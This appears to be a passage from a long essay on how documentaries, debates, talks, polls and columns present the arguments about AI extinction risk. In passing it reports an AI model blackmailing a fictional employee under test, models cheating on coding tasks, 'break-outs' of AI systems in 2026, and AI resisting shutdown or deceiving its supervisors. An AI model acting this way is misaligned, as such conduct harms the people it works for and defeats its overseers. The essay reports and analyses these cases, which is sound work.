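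He has also found that a week of reading can leave a basic gap in his understanding. Several days into preparing to interview Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), he noticed that he did not understand how the method changes an AI. In other kinds of training, a computer can calculate how each number inside the model contributed to an error. A reward comes from outside the model, from a game or a person, so he could not see how the computer would work out which numbers to change. The usual method is to adjust the numbers so that the actions that came before the reward become more likely. This matters for AI risk because developers reinforce whatever the system did to earn the reward, including anything they failed to notice.

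Patel found the gap by trying to work out how the method operates, which is also how Rozenblit and Keil got people to see that they did not understand zips. He now builds this kind of test into his preparation. When he needs to understand a common type of algorithm, he writes the code for it himself, and if he can't, he makes a spreadsheet or writes a blog post. He explains his view of a subject to a friend to see whether the parts fit together. He noticed that he had forgotten most of what he once knew for earlier interviews, which he calls "kind of tragic", so he also puts what he learns on flashcards.

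Patel claims only that after a week or two of preparation he can usually draw insights from a leading expert, even if he could not have had them himself. This account is his own, published by a company that sells financial services, and nobody has compared his interviews with those of less diligent hosts. But his interview with Yudkowsky, recorded a few weeks after the Bankless episode, at least differed from it in the way his account would predict. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Patel describes the interview as four hours of trying to come up with reasons why AI might not kill everyone. He directs impatient listeners to a stretch of almost 70 minutes in which the two men debate the main reasons Patel still thought doom unlikely.

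Both interviews gave Yudkowsky time to explain himself, but with Patel he also had to spend more than an hour answering someone who had arrived with reasons to disagree. A longer Bankless episode would probably not have had the same effect, because Adams and Hoffman ran out of objections well before the episode ended. However, a host who prepares by learning a field from its insiders may stop asking about what puzzles outsiders. Patel's listeners are mostly interested in technology already, and a newcomer might learn more from a host who asks the kind of questions a ten-year-old would, as Adams did, if somebody followed them up.

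### A father-to-be asks the experts

Daniel Roher won an Oscar for a documentary about the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. He then began a film about AI, and learned while making it that his wife was pregnant. "The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist", which he directed with Charlie Tyrell, follows his attempt to find out what kind of world his son will live in. It premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2026 and reached American cinemas on 27 March.

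Roher interviews his guests in groups, starting with worried researchers, who frighten him. His wife tells him to find some hope, so he visits optimists, who say that there has never been a better time to be born. Critics of the industry then describe present harms such as deepfakes and inequality, and other guests explain the race between companies. Finally, he meets some of the people who run those companies, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. Mark Zuckerberg declined to take part, and Elon Musk agreed but didn't appear. After a false ending with hopeful pictures of babies, the film closes by asking viewers to act.

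In the worried section, Jeffrey Ladish, who tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, explains instrumental convergence. He says that an AI can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, and compares people to ants whose nest lies in the path of a new road. Most readers of the September 2026 news coverage would have missed this step in the argument. The film is weaker on the step before it. In *Movie Review*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz admired the film but could not remember hearing the word "alignment" in it. Viewers who miss that earlier step may reasonably wonder why anyone would give a powerful AI a harmful goal.

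The optimists make an even less complete case. By Mowshowitz's account, they argue almost entirely that technology will be good for people because it has been before. He counts this in the film's favour because he thinks it lets viewers see that people who aren't worried have no good arguments, but it shows only that these optimists didn't present any. Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development, are enthusiasts for technology in general. Pope's objections to the evolution analogy would have tested the case for worry much better, and a viewer of "The AI Doc" would not learn that such objections exist.

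The film lasts an hour and 44 minutes, and its cast lists and reviews name at least 24 interviewees. Even if it had no family scenes or animation, they would average just over four minutes each, while Yudkowsky had an hour and a half on Bankless. The audience sees a series of short statements by people who rarely answer one another, though Roher may have spoken to each of them for hours.

### "Too much access and not enough thought"

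According to Apple TV's *The AI Doc* (2026), 49 of 57 critics reviewed the film favourably. By mid-September it was on Netflix and other large platforms. The Center for Humane Technology announced in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people could now see it, a figure for potential rather than actual viewers. The organisation's three co-founders appear in the film, so it isn't a neutral observer.

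Critics who disliked the film mostly complained that Roher let his guests talk. In The Verge, Pulliam-Moore (2026) wrote in *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece for doomers and accelerationists* that it suffers from "too much access and not enough thought". Screen Daily's reviewer found it lacking in perspective and curiosity, and TheWrap's reviewer, in *‘The AI Doc’ Review*, compared it to Cliff's Notes, the study guides that students read instead of the book. Emily Bender, a linguist who appears in the film, had expected Roher to help his audience make sense of the arguments about AI. But in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) call the film "a vehicle for hype".

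The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt gives the most specific criticism in Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, which picks out three claims that Roher did not challenge. In one scene he asks about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed a fictional employee. "And nobody taught it to do that?" he says, and Ladish answers that it learned to on its own. Weiss-Blatt objects that the researchers had put the model under heavy pressure and tried hundreds of prompts before they got this result. Both descriptions are partly right. Nobody trained the model to blackmail people, but the researchers built a situation in which blackmail was the obvious way out. Roher could have brought this out by asking what the model had been told and what else it could have done.

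Another guest, Connor Leahy, tells Roher that selling a sandwich is more heavily regulated than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt replies that laws on discrimination, fraud, privacy and much else already cover AI. That is true, and it weakens Leahy's comparison. But most of those laws apply when somebody uses AI to do harm, and they don't require an inspector to approve a powerful model before its release, which is presumably what Leahy had in mind. The third claim comes from the journalist Karen Hao, who warns that data centres might leave people short of drinking water. Weiss-Blatt notes that in one dry Arizona county data centres used about 3% as much water as golf courses, although a county-wide figure can't rule out a shortage in a particular town.

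Her larger complaint is less convincing. She says the film practises false balance, treating two sides as equals when the evidence overwhelmingly favours one. That would be fair if AI researchers agreed that the danger is negligible, but the AI Impacts survey showed that they don't. She also describes Yudkowsky as a Harry Potter fan fiction author, which is accurate but doesn't answer his argument.

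Roher was gentle with the company heads too. When he asked Altman how to make AI safe, Altman said that OpenAI releases its systems gradually, tests them and can use its lead over competitors to be careful. An informed interviewer could have asked how useful the tests are if a system can recognise them, and what happens when OpenAI loses its lead. Mowshowitz thinks Roher was right not to attempt a hostile interview, because he lacked the knowledge for one and would have got less out of his guests. That was a sound choice for someone in Roher's position, but it meant that the most powerful people in the film got the easiest questions.

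Defenders of the film say it is meant for beginners. Fox News thought it would suit a science class, and Book and Film Globe's *‘The A.I. Doc’ Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI* called it an essential primer. A primer can leave out a lot, as long as people know where to go next. Book and Film Globe suggests a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two essays by Amodei and another by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer. These writers disagree about how well things will turn out, but none of them doubts that AI will soon be immensely powerful. The viewer guide on Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc* page offers discussion questions, the organisation's own policy proposals and a movement to join. Someone who followed both sets of suggestions would learn more about the worry but very little about the reasons to doubt it.

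### How a layperson can choose between experts

Roher could not check what his guests told him, and they contradicted each other. The philosopher Alvin Goldman analysed this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He argued that a layperson usually can't judge the technical claims of two disagreeing experts, but may still find evidence about which one to trust, and he described five kinds of such evidence.

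The first is how the experts argue. A layperson who can't follow every premise can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other ignores them, though Goldman warned that a quick, smooth debater may just be good at debating. Roher could have collected this evidence by putting one guest's objections to another, for example by asking Verdon what would give an AI different goals from the ones Ladish described. Most guests answered Roher and not each other. The worried guests accept the optimists' main point, that AI could bring great benefits, but reply that this doesn't make it safe. The optimists hardly address the worried guests' arguments, which is some evidence against those optimists, though not against every sceptic.

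The second kind is agreement among other experts, which is easy to overcount. Suppose one independent expert's endorsement doubles the odds that a claim is true. Ten such endorsements would multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024. But if nine of the ten experts would repeat whatever the tenth said, the odds only double. Several of Roher's worried guests know each other and have read the same writers, so their number overstates the evidence, and the same is true of the technology optimists. Muldowney and Bender suspect that he took most of his guests from Time magazine's 2023 list of influential people in AI, which would have favoured those with the most memorable opinions. A survey of thousands of researchers is a better guide to what experts think, and would have shown Roher that both Yudkowsky's near-certainty and Verdon's confidence are unusual.

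Third, a layperson can look at these experts' standing among other experts, including their degrees and posts. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University who also appears in the film, has far better academic credentials than Yudkowsky, who taught himself. Her credentials are good evidence that she knows how AI systems work, but weaker evidence that she knows what a system cleverer than all humans would do, because no university examines anyone on that.

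The fourth kind of evidence is about interests and biases, which nearly every guest has. The company heads want customers and investors. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, seems in the film to stand between the two camps, but Weiss-Blatt reports that his organisation received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. She adds that he had approached the film's producers about AI before they chose the subject, and that the code on screen at the end leads to his campaign. Viewers should know about these ties, which are a reason to check what Harris says, particularly when he passes on other people's opinions. In one much-quoted line, he says he has friends working on AI risk who think "their kids won't see high school". *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* took the line as a sign that the people who know most are terrified.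 But nobody asked Harris who these friends were, what they had predicted before, or how many others in the field disagreed.

Past predictions are Goldman's fifth kind of evidence, and he thought them especially useful. A layperson can't follow an astronomer's calculations, but can check whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. Pope uses this kind of evidence against Yudkowsky, quoting an old passage in which Yudkowsky mocked the idea that a network would become intelligent because it resembled a brain. The passage is weak evidence, because Yudkowsky was attacking a bad argument for neural networks, which isn't quite the same as predicting that they would fail. A clearer example comes from a written debate with Christiano, in which Yudkowsky assumed that a method for training AI to generate images could not have worked at the first attempt. The method's inventor says that it worked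 within a day.

Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, and someone who forecasts AI progress well may still be wrong about its dangers. But Roher could have asked every guest in *The AI Doc* (2026) what they had expected AI to be able to do by 2026, and looked up whether they had said so at the time, without knowing how AI works. In October 2026 he told Democracy Now! that he was "really scared" and was struggling to keep what he had learned apart from the rest of his life. By then he had met more of the leading figures in AI than almost any other layperson, but his film gives little sign that he had found a way to tell which of them to believe.

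## Live events with a vote before and after: the 2023 Munk Debate and a 2026 Harvard talk

The people who disagreed in Roher's film rarely answered each other. In a live debate they have to, and the organisers can poll the audience before and after to see how far opinion moved. Such polls showed that audiences became slightly less worried about extinction risk after a debate in Toronto in 2023, and more worried after a book talk at Harvard in 2026.

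### Four scientists in Toronto

The Munk Debates are a Canadian series in which the side that gains votes during the evening wins. On 22 June 2023, about three weeks after the Statement on AI Risk came out, four scientists debated the motion "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat" at a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. Yoshua Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it. Each speaker had a six-minute opening and a short rebuttal, and then all four talked for about 40 minutes before their closing statements.

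The economist Joshua Gans, in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, summarised each debater's case the next day. Tegmark argued that superintelligent machines might pursue their objectives in ways nobody intended, outcompete humans as a species, or help evil people kill everyone. Bengio said that recent models had completely surprised him and that AI was moving fast enough to need precautions now. LeCun answered that engineers had put safeguards on dangerous technologies before and would do so again. Mitchell doubted that superintelligent machines would arrive soon, and thought that if they did, their intelligence would stop them from destroying the planet.

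LeCun and Mitchell therefore rejected different steps of the argument about losing control. Mitchell mainly denied the first step, that companies will succeed in building such systems. LeCun thought human-level AI might be 5 to 20 years away, but denied the second step, that nobody will know how to make it do what people intend. Someone who agreed with either of them would have voted against the motion, but evidence of rapid progress in AI would refute only Mitchell's objection.

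### A swing of three points

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing against the motion and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, which implies a final vote of 64% to 36%. People who watched the recording have reported final support of 61% or 63%.

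Even the official figure is uncertain, because the voting system failed at the end of the evening and the organisers had to collect the second vote by email. If supporters of the motion were a little less likely than opponents to reply, that alone could have produced a three-point swing.

Munk Debates (2023) said that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but this confuses the net swing with the number of people who switched. Suppose 9% of each side changed their minds. The supporters, who started with 67% of the audience, would lose about six points and gain about three from the other 33%. The net swing would be about three points, although 9% of the audience had switched and both pairs of speakers had been equally persuasive. Judging a debate by its swing therefore favours the side that starts behind, because the other side has more people to lose.

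### How the speakers talked past each other

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, analysed the debate a few days later. He thought the speakers had often argued about different questions without noticing.

One disagreement was whether to count the work that people will do to prevent a disaster. LeCun said there was no existential threat because engineers would deal with it, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to recognise the threat so that engineers would deal with it. Byrnes compared this to fires in a city. A visitor can reasonably say that fires hardly ever spread, but the fire chief has to treat their spread as a serious danger because it is rare only while the fire department does its job. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore vote differently on the motion.

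The speakers also spent a lot of time on how soon superhuman AI might arrive and whether it would develop from language models, though the motion mentions neither. Byrnes pointed out that if astronomers found a meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would hesitate to call it an existential threat. He is right about the motion's wording, but timing matters more with AI than with his meteor because a long delay gives researchers time to solve alignment. Someone who expects superhuman AI in a hundred years therefore has some reason to think the danger is smaller as well as further off.

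All four speakers and the moderator shifted between discussing how large the risk is and what governments should do about it. Byrnes considered the risk very serious but weakly opposed a proposed ban on training very large models. A listener who treats the two questions as one may vote that the risk is small because they dislike regulation, or that it is large because they dislike technology companies.

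Mitchell also raised the familiar objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Byrnes replied that this assumes the motion is false without showing that it is. If AI has more than a 10% chance of causing extinction within 50 years, as he believes, it deserves attention even if other problems then get less, and if the chance is negligible, the argument about distraction is unnecessary. This is a good reply, because the motion was about whether the threat exists.

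Byrnes then tried to find the crux of the disagreement with each opponent. He thought LeCun's was technical. LeCun had published an outline of how to build human-level AI that would stay obedient, and Byrnes thought the design would produce systems that pursue their own interests instead. If Byrnes is right, LeCun can't rely on good AI to stop bad AI either, for the reason Yudkowsky gave Adams. For Mitchell, part of the crux was whether anyone can be 99% sure that AI is more than 30 years from human level, given how much the field had changed in the previous 30. An hour on either question would probably have taught the audience more than the debate did, though the one about LeCun's design would have been too technical to hold most people's attention.

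### What a debate rewards

Debaters who want votes have little reason to admit that an opponent is partly right, or to explain that the answer depends on what the motion means. They also do better with arguments the audience already knows. A speaker can say in a few seconds that people have always been afraid of new technology, but needs several minutes to explain why a system with a harmless goal might avoid being switched off, and may have only six. Tegmark made a similarly quick argument for the other side when he described weapons progressing from sticks to guns to bombs. These comparisons are easy to follow but provide little evidence about AI.

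Gans attended the debate and found all four speakers too superficial to be convincing. He was firmly opposed to the motion before and after, and complained that nobody had given his three main reasons. The first was that wiping out humanity would be difficult and a patient superintelligence would gain little from it. The second was that a machine might hold back from improving itself because, like people now, it would risk losing control of something cleverer than itself. The third was that if hostile superintelligences were common, some should have reached Earth from other planets by now.

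The second reason is the most interesting, but AI companies already have that problem and are going ahead anyway, so a machine might do the same. The third is weak, because the lack of visitors could also mean that nobody else has built such machines. Still, Gans could explain why he disagreed in more depth than either speaker on his side did on stage, and the vote counted him as one unchanged "no".

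The Munk Debates podcast episode *Munk Dialogue on AI* contains the interviews that the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, held with each of the four speakers before the event. The speakers explained their cases at greater length there, but without an opponent.

### The book behind the Harvard talk

The Harvard event was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book's central claim is that methods like today's will produce AI systems with complicated, unpredictable preferences that almost certainly conflict with human ones. It predicts that once such systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of getting what they want. The book also argues, as Yudkowsky did on Bankless, that engineers will get only one try, because whatever works on weak AI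 must also work the first time on a system strong enough to defeat humanity.

The book's title is a conditional claim, and far more confident than most estimates of the risk. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers parables where it needs evidence. The chapter on why AI will have the wrong preferences contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but by their account almost no research on real systems. The three founded the AI company Mechanize and say that others accuse their work of endangering the world, so they have a stake in whether AI is seen as dangerous.

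The book's online supplement lists real incidents, such as a model that resorted to blackmail, one that cheated on coding tasks and one that called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares present these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are human behaviors, so the list fits the theory that AI picks up human drives at least as well as it fits the theory of alien ones. This is a good reply to the claim that the drives are alien, but it is less reassuring about the danger. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a single human with superhuman intelligence and selfish preferences could also be a disaster.

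A second complaint is that no observation could count against the book's theory. If a chatbot behaves badly, that confirms the theory, and if it behaves well, it may only be playing a role. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. Defenders of the book reply that some failures may appear only in systems much more capable than today's, so an argument about them has to rest partly on logic. That is true, but it is much easier to show by logic that a failure is possible than that it is nearly certain, which is what the book's title claims.

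The critics' best point is against the idea that there is only a single try. They expect a long middle stage in which AI can sometimes resist control but can't take over, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. During that stage engineers could notice faults and fix them, as they have from GPT-1 to GPT-5. The break-outs of summer 2026, which came after the essay, fit both views. The book would lead people to expect them, and its critics would expect the companies to find out in time, as they did. The two sides disagree about whether a more capable system would let itself be caught in the same way.

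### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares summarised the book's case at Harvard in a talk of about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and people in AI safety. He asked, for instance, whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human data, a point Pope had also made against Yudkowsky. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

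About 180 people came to the Harvard talk, and 89 of them answered a short anonymous survey both before and after. Kestin and Soares (2026) report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the midpoint of its range.

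The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered theirs and 54 didn't change them. The next table groups people by how much they said they had heard about the subject before, leaving out one person who had heard nothing.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | No change | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
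| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The abstract gives more prominence to the median, which rose from 50% to 70%. With these ranges, the median can't move by a few points. It stays at 50% until enough people cross 60%, then jumps to 70%, so a small shift in opinion can look dramatic.

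People's average confidence in their answers also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among the 15 people who had heard only a little before. Agreement with the Statement on AI Risk started at 93%, which left little room for it to rise, and ended at 96%.

### Whether the talk informed anyone

A split of 29 to 6 would be extremely rare if people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go up or down, so something about the evening probably raised estimates. Kestin and Soares also think people gained "greater clarity", because those who changed their estimates tended to become more confident. But nobody asked the audience to explain anything, and people persuaded of something false would also change their estimates and feel surer. Rozenblit and Keil's procedure would have been a useful check. If the newcomers had tried to write down why training might give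 a system the wrong goals, some of that extra 0.80 might have disappeared.

The newcomers' estimates were about as high before the talk as those of people who knew the subject well, but higher afterwards. This is odd, because if the newcomers had only learned what the others already knew, they would have no obvious reason to end up more worried than the others. Perhaps their estimates will fall once they have heard more objections, but the survey ended that evening, so it can't show whether they did.

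The drop among the experts is too small to interpret, because only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers. If each of the two was equally likely to go up or down, both would go down one time in four. Kestin and Soares warn that the group is tiny, but suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with objections such as the one about language models. The eight who didn't move may also have already heard the arguments.

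The survey asked about familiarity only after the event, which may partly explain the pattern in the table. People who were surprised by the talk might have decided afterward that they had known little, and people who were unmoved might have said they already knew the material. Either would make newcomers look more likely to change their minds than they were.

The audience was also unusual, since its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed with a statement that only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with in a 2024 survey. The median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave 5% on a similar question, a tenth of this audience's starting figure, though that question did not include the assumption that companies would be unimpeded. Some attendees may also have given a higher number to be polite.

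Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems, including the self-selected audience and the social pressure. But both of them had been on stage, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk about his book. A more informative experiment would send half of a similar audience to hear Soares and the other half to hear Mitchell, and have an outsider run the survey. If newcomers in both groups moved towards the speaker they had heard and felt surer, the Harvard result would be little evidence of the strength of the book's argument.

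### A weekend with a test before and after

Political scientists have developed a format that does check what people learn, called a deliberative poll. Organisers recruit a sample that resembles the population, give everyone balanced briefing materials, and let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts who disagree. Participants answer the same survey before and after.

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a community forum that Meta and Stanford University ran in October 2023 on how AI chatbots should behave. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals, such as whether chatbots should seem human. Another 1,108 volunteers only filled in the surveys. Participants answered five factual questions, all covered in the briefing materials. The table gives the share who answered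 correctly before and after the forum.

| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way of using chatbots | 40% → 45% | 40% → 45% | 60% → 63% | 69% → 76% |
| Challenges of using them | 23% → 26% | 31% → 43% | 33% → 47% | 51% → 63% |
| How they work | 38% → 37% | 44% → 49% | 41% → 47% | 30% → 37% |
| What "hallucinations" are | 25% → 33% | 40% → 60% | 29% → 46% | 34% → 50% |
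| What data they learn from | 23% → 27% | 28% → 41% | 13% → 21% | 20% → 24% |

People learned something, but less than the effort might suggest. The average American participant's score rose from about two correct answers out of five to two and a half. After a weekend of learning about chatbots, nearly two-thirds of the American participants still could not pick out an accurate description of how chatbots work. The published scores cover only the participants, so some of the gain may come from having seen the questions before. An hour-long talk is unlikely to teach people more than the weekend did.

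After the discussions, more people in all four countries thought AI had a positive impact, but more also agreed that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data. The Harvard vote used a single number to measure everything a person had taken in. Meta sells chatbots and chose the countries, so it was no more neutral than Soares. However, an advisory committee vetted the materials, and the surveys included people who had not taken part in the discussions.

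What people learn at such events depends on what the organisers teach. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports a deliberative poll in Norway on using AI to help decide where refugees live, who gets support finding work and who gets parole. Participants became more supportive of AI as they learned about these uses, while Harvard's audience became more worried as it heard about superintelligence. These results don't conflict, because a person could sensibly learn from both events and support using AI to help place refugees while still fearing AI that runs companies.

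More of these events have followed, mostly on uses of AI that governments and companies are already deciding about. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025 in which 254 people discussed a Colorado law on software that makes decisions about work, housing and healthcare. The lab has also worked with Meta, Microsoft and other companies on a forum about AI agents. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 citizens drew up 20 proposals, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Nobody seems to have held a deliberative poll on whether people could lose control of AI.

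In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments should decide how fast the most advanced AI develops. Its members would need to understand the argument about losing control of AI. Organisers could test this by asking why worried researchers expect a system with a harmless goal to avoid being switched off, or which step of the argument LeCun rejects. Experts who disagree about the conclusion, such as Bengio and LeCun, would mark the answers the same way.

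## Newspaper columns for and against extinction risk, with their arguments written out

A newspaper column is easier to examine than a speech or a debate because readers can stop, number the steps in its argument and work out which one the conclusion depends on. Columns about AI often mix reasons about AI itself, such as how a system got out of its test environment, with reasons about the people who warn of it, such as what they stand to earn. A columnist can have many reasons of the second kind and still know little about the danger.

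### Tyler Cowen and Scott Alexander, March 2023

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on his blog Marginal Revolution on 27 March 2023. The news site The Free Press reprinted it in May. Cowen (2023) argued roughly as follows.

1. Nobody can predict the long-run effects of a radical new technology. Nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring.
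2. So every specific future, including one in which AI kills everyone, is only a distant possibility.
3. Long discussions make extinction seem likelier than it is, because destruction is easier to describe than the way a complicated society holds together.
4. The calm that most living Americans have known is ending anyway, so halting AI would not preserve it.
5. AI promises immense benefits, and if America waits, China may lead instead.
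6. So "we should take the plunge".

Cowen did not dismiss safety research. He supported work on alignment and had funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

Scott Alexander replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He attacked the move from the first step to the second, which he summarized as claiming that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, he argued, people would be unable to predict what the aliens would do and would not find that uncertainty reassuring.

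Alexander then looked for a better version of the second step. Perhaps Cowen meant that inventions have never wiped out humanity, so the base rate (how often such things have happened before) is about zero. But someone else could count the times a more intelligent human species has appeared. In Alexander's telling, the older species died out every time, so that base rate is about 100%, and Cowen gave no reason to prefer one comparison to the other. Or perhaps he meant that extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. But anyone can make such a list longer, and its items aren't equally likely. Different futures can also end the same way. If a hundred futures each have a 1% chance and thirty of them end with people losing control, the chance of losing control is 30%, even though each one is "distant".

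The last version was that an unproven danger counts as zero. Alexander compared this to early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, though nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander showed that Cowen's second step does not follow from the first, but Alexander's own rule for uncertainty has a similar fault. He wrote that someone with no idea whether a statement is true should give it 50%. The rule gives 50% each to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little", for a total of 150%. He put the chance of extinction at 33% and said he had thought about it a lot, but did not show how he arrived at the figure.

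He also didn't address the fourth and fifth steps, which form a separate argument that doesn't depend on the second. Someone who puts the risk at 10% might still want to go ahead if stopping were impossible, or if it only handed the technology to a less careful government. Cowen was right that the alternative to AI is not a safe and unchanging world. But he ruled out international cooperation in two sentences, citing the failures of the United Nations and the World Trade Organization. He also gave the same answer to slowing AI down as to halting it, that the old calm is ending anyway, which doesn't rule out that a slower pace would be safer.

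He also criticized his opponents, calling nearly all the responses he had seen "copes" and warning readers against nine-part arguments built on eleven-year-old ideas from the online forum LessWrong. But an argument's length and age don't make it wrong.

### Cowen asks for a model

In April 2023 Cowen wrote a post titled "Does natural selection favor AIs over humans? Model this!" in response to a paper claiming that it does. He wanted people worried about AI to write their argument as a mathematical model, so that others could inspect its assumptions. The next month, on the economist Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk, he complained that nobody had produced one in about 20 years of serious discussion. According to the episode description, which he reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he also thinks worried people are too willing to give the state more power in response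 to a risk that is far from certain.

Some readers answered that models already existed, such as Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when computers would be powerful enough to train human-level AI. But that forecast addresses the first step of the argument for losing control, not whether a system would resist its operators. One reader built a simple model in which alignment improves at first and then collapses once AI becomes better at deceiving people than they are at supervising it. The reader sent it to Cowen, and they agreed that it was not evidence. Others thought Cowen was asking for the wrong tool, since physicists can model a nuclear explosion but nobody has an equation for whether a government will decide to build a bomb.

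The blog post *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023) drew attention to the writer Rohit Krishnan's version of the Drake equation. Astronomers use the original to estimate how many civilisations exist in the galaxy, by multiplying factors such as the share of stars with planets. Multiplying the probabilities of the five steps is the same kind of model. It makes the assumptions visible, as Cowen wanted, but someone still has to estimate each probability. The forecast behind "AI 2027" was also a formal model, and its dates depended heavily on one doubtful assumption.

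Cowen's demand for a model is also hard to reconcile with the first step of his argument, that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology. If that is true, no model of those effects should convince him. He also didn't offer a model for his own prediction that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad.

A November column in Advisor Perspectives (2023) made the related complaint that pessimists lack the large body of peer-reviewed research behind warnings about climate change. That was fair at the time, but the sceptics lacked such research too, and mostly made their case in interviews and opinion pieces.

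By September 2026 Cowen was asking people worried about AI for predictions that an investor could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that he had received many, mostly advice to buy. Friends who worry about AI had told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They expect AI to transform the economy and then perhaps kill everyone, and an investor can profit only from the first part. Share prices therefore do little to show whether people fear AI or are thrilled by it.

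### Three popular arguments as premises and conclusions

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) noted that philosophers had written a lot about why AI might end humanity but hardly anything systematic about why it might not. They collected objections from the press and rewrote the three they considered most popular as formal arguments. They warn that there may be no critic who fully endorses these reconstructions. One of the seven philosophers and social scientists who wrote the paper works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.

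| | Distraction | Human frailty | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| First premise | Talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy, and turns companies and politicians towards future AI | AI can threaten humanity only through human failings, such as careless design or weak regulation | A superintelligent AI can threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints |
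| Second premise | Anything with those effects distracts from present harms | Reducing those failings would reduce the danger, and is worth doing anyway | People can step in at every checkpoint |
| Third premise | | If so, AI takeover needs little separate attention | |
| Conclusion | Talk of extinction distracts from present harms | AI takeover needs little separate attention | People can prevent the threat |
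| Premise that carries the weight | Second | Third | Second |

The frailty argument is right that good engineering and good laws would prevent many disasters, whether or not anyone believes in superintelligence. But the third premise doesn't follow from that. Investigators can trace almost any plane crash to somebody's mistake, but they still have to study how wings break. Swoboda and colleagues add that a defender can rescue the first premise from every counterexample by calling whatever went wrong a human failing. The premise then becomes true by definition and no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

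The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the shortest version of the checkpoint argument when he wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof computer is simple: "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and then turn it off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, mainly from misuse. Other checkpoints are the decisions to give AI control of weapons and to automate the whole economy. Until the economy is automated, AI depends on people for electricity and chips.

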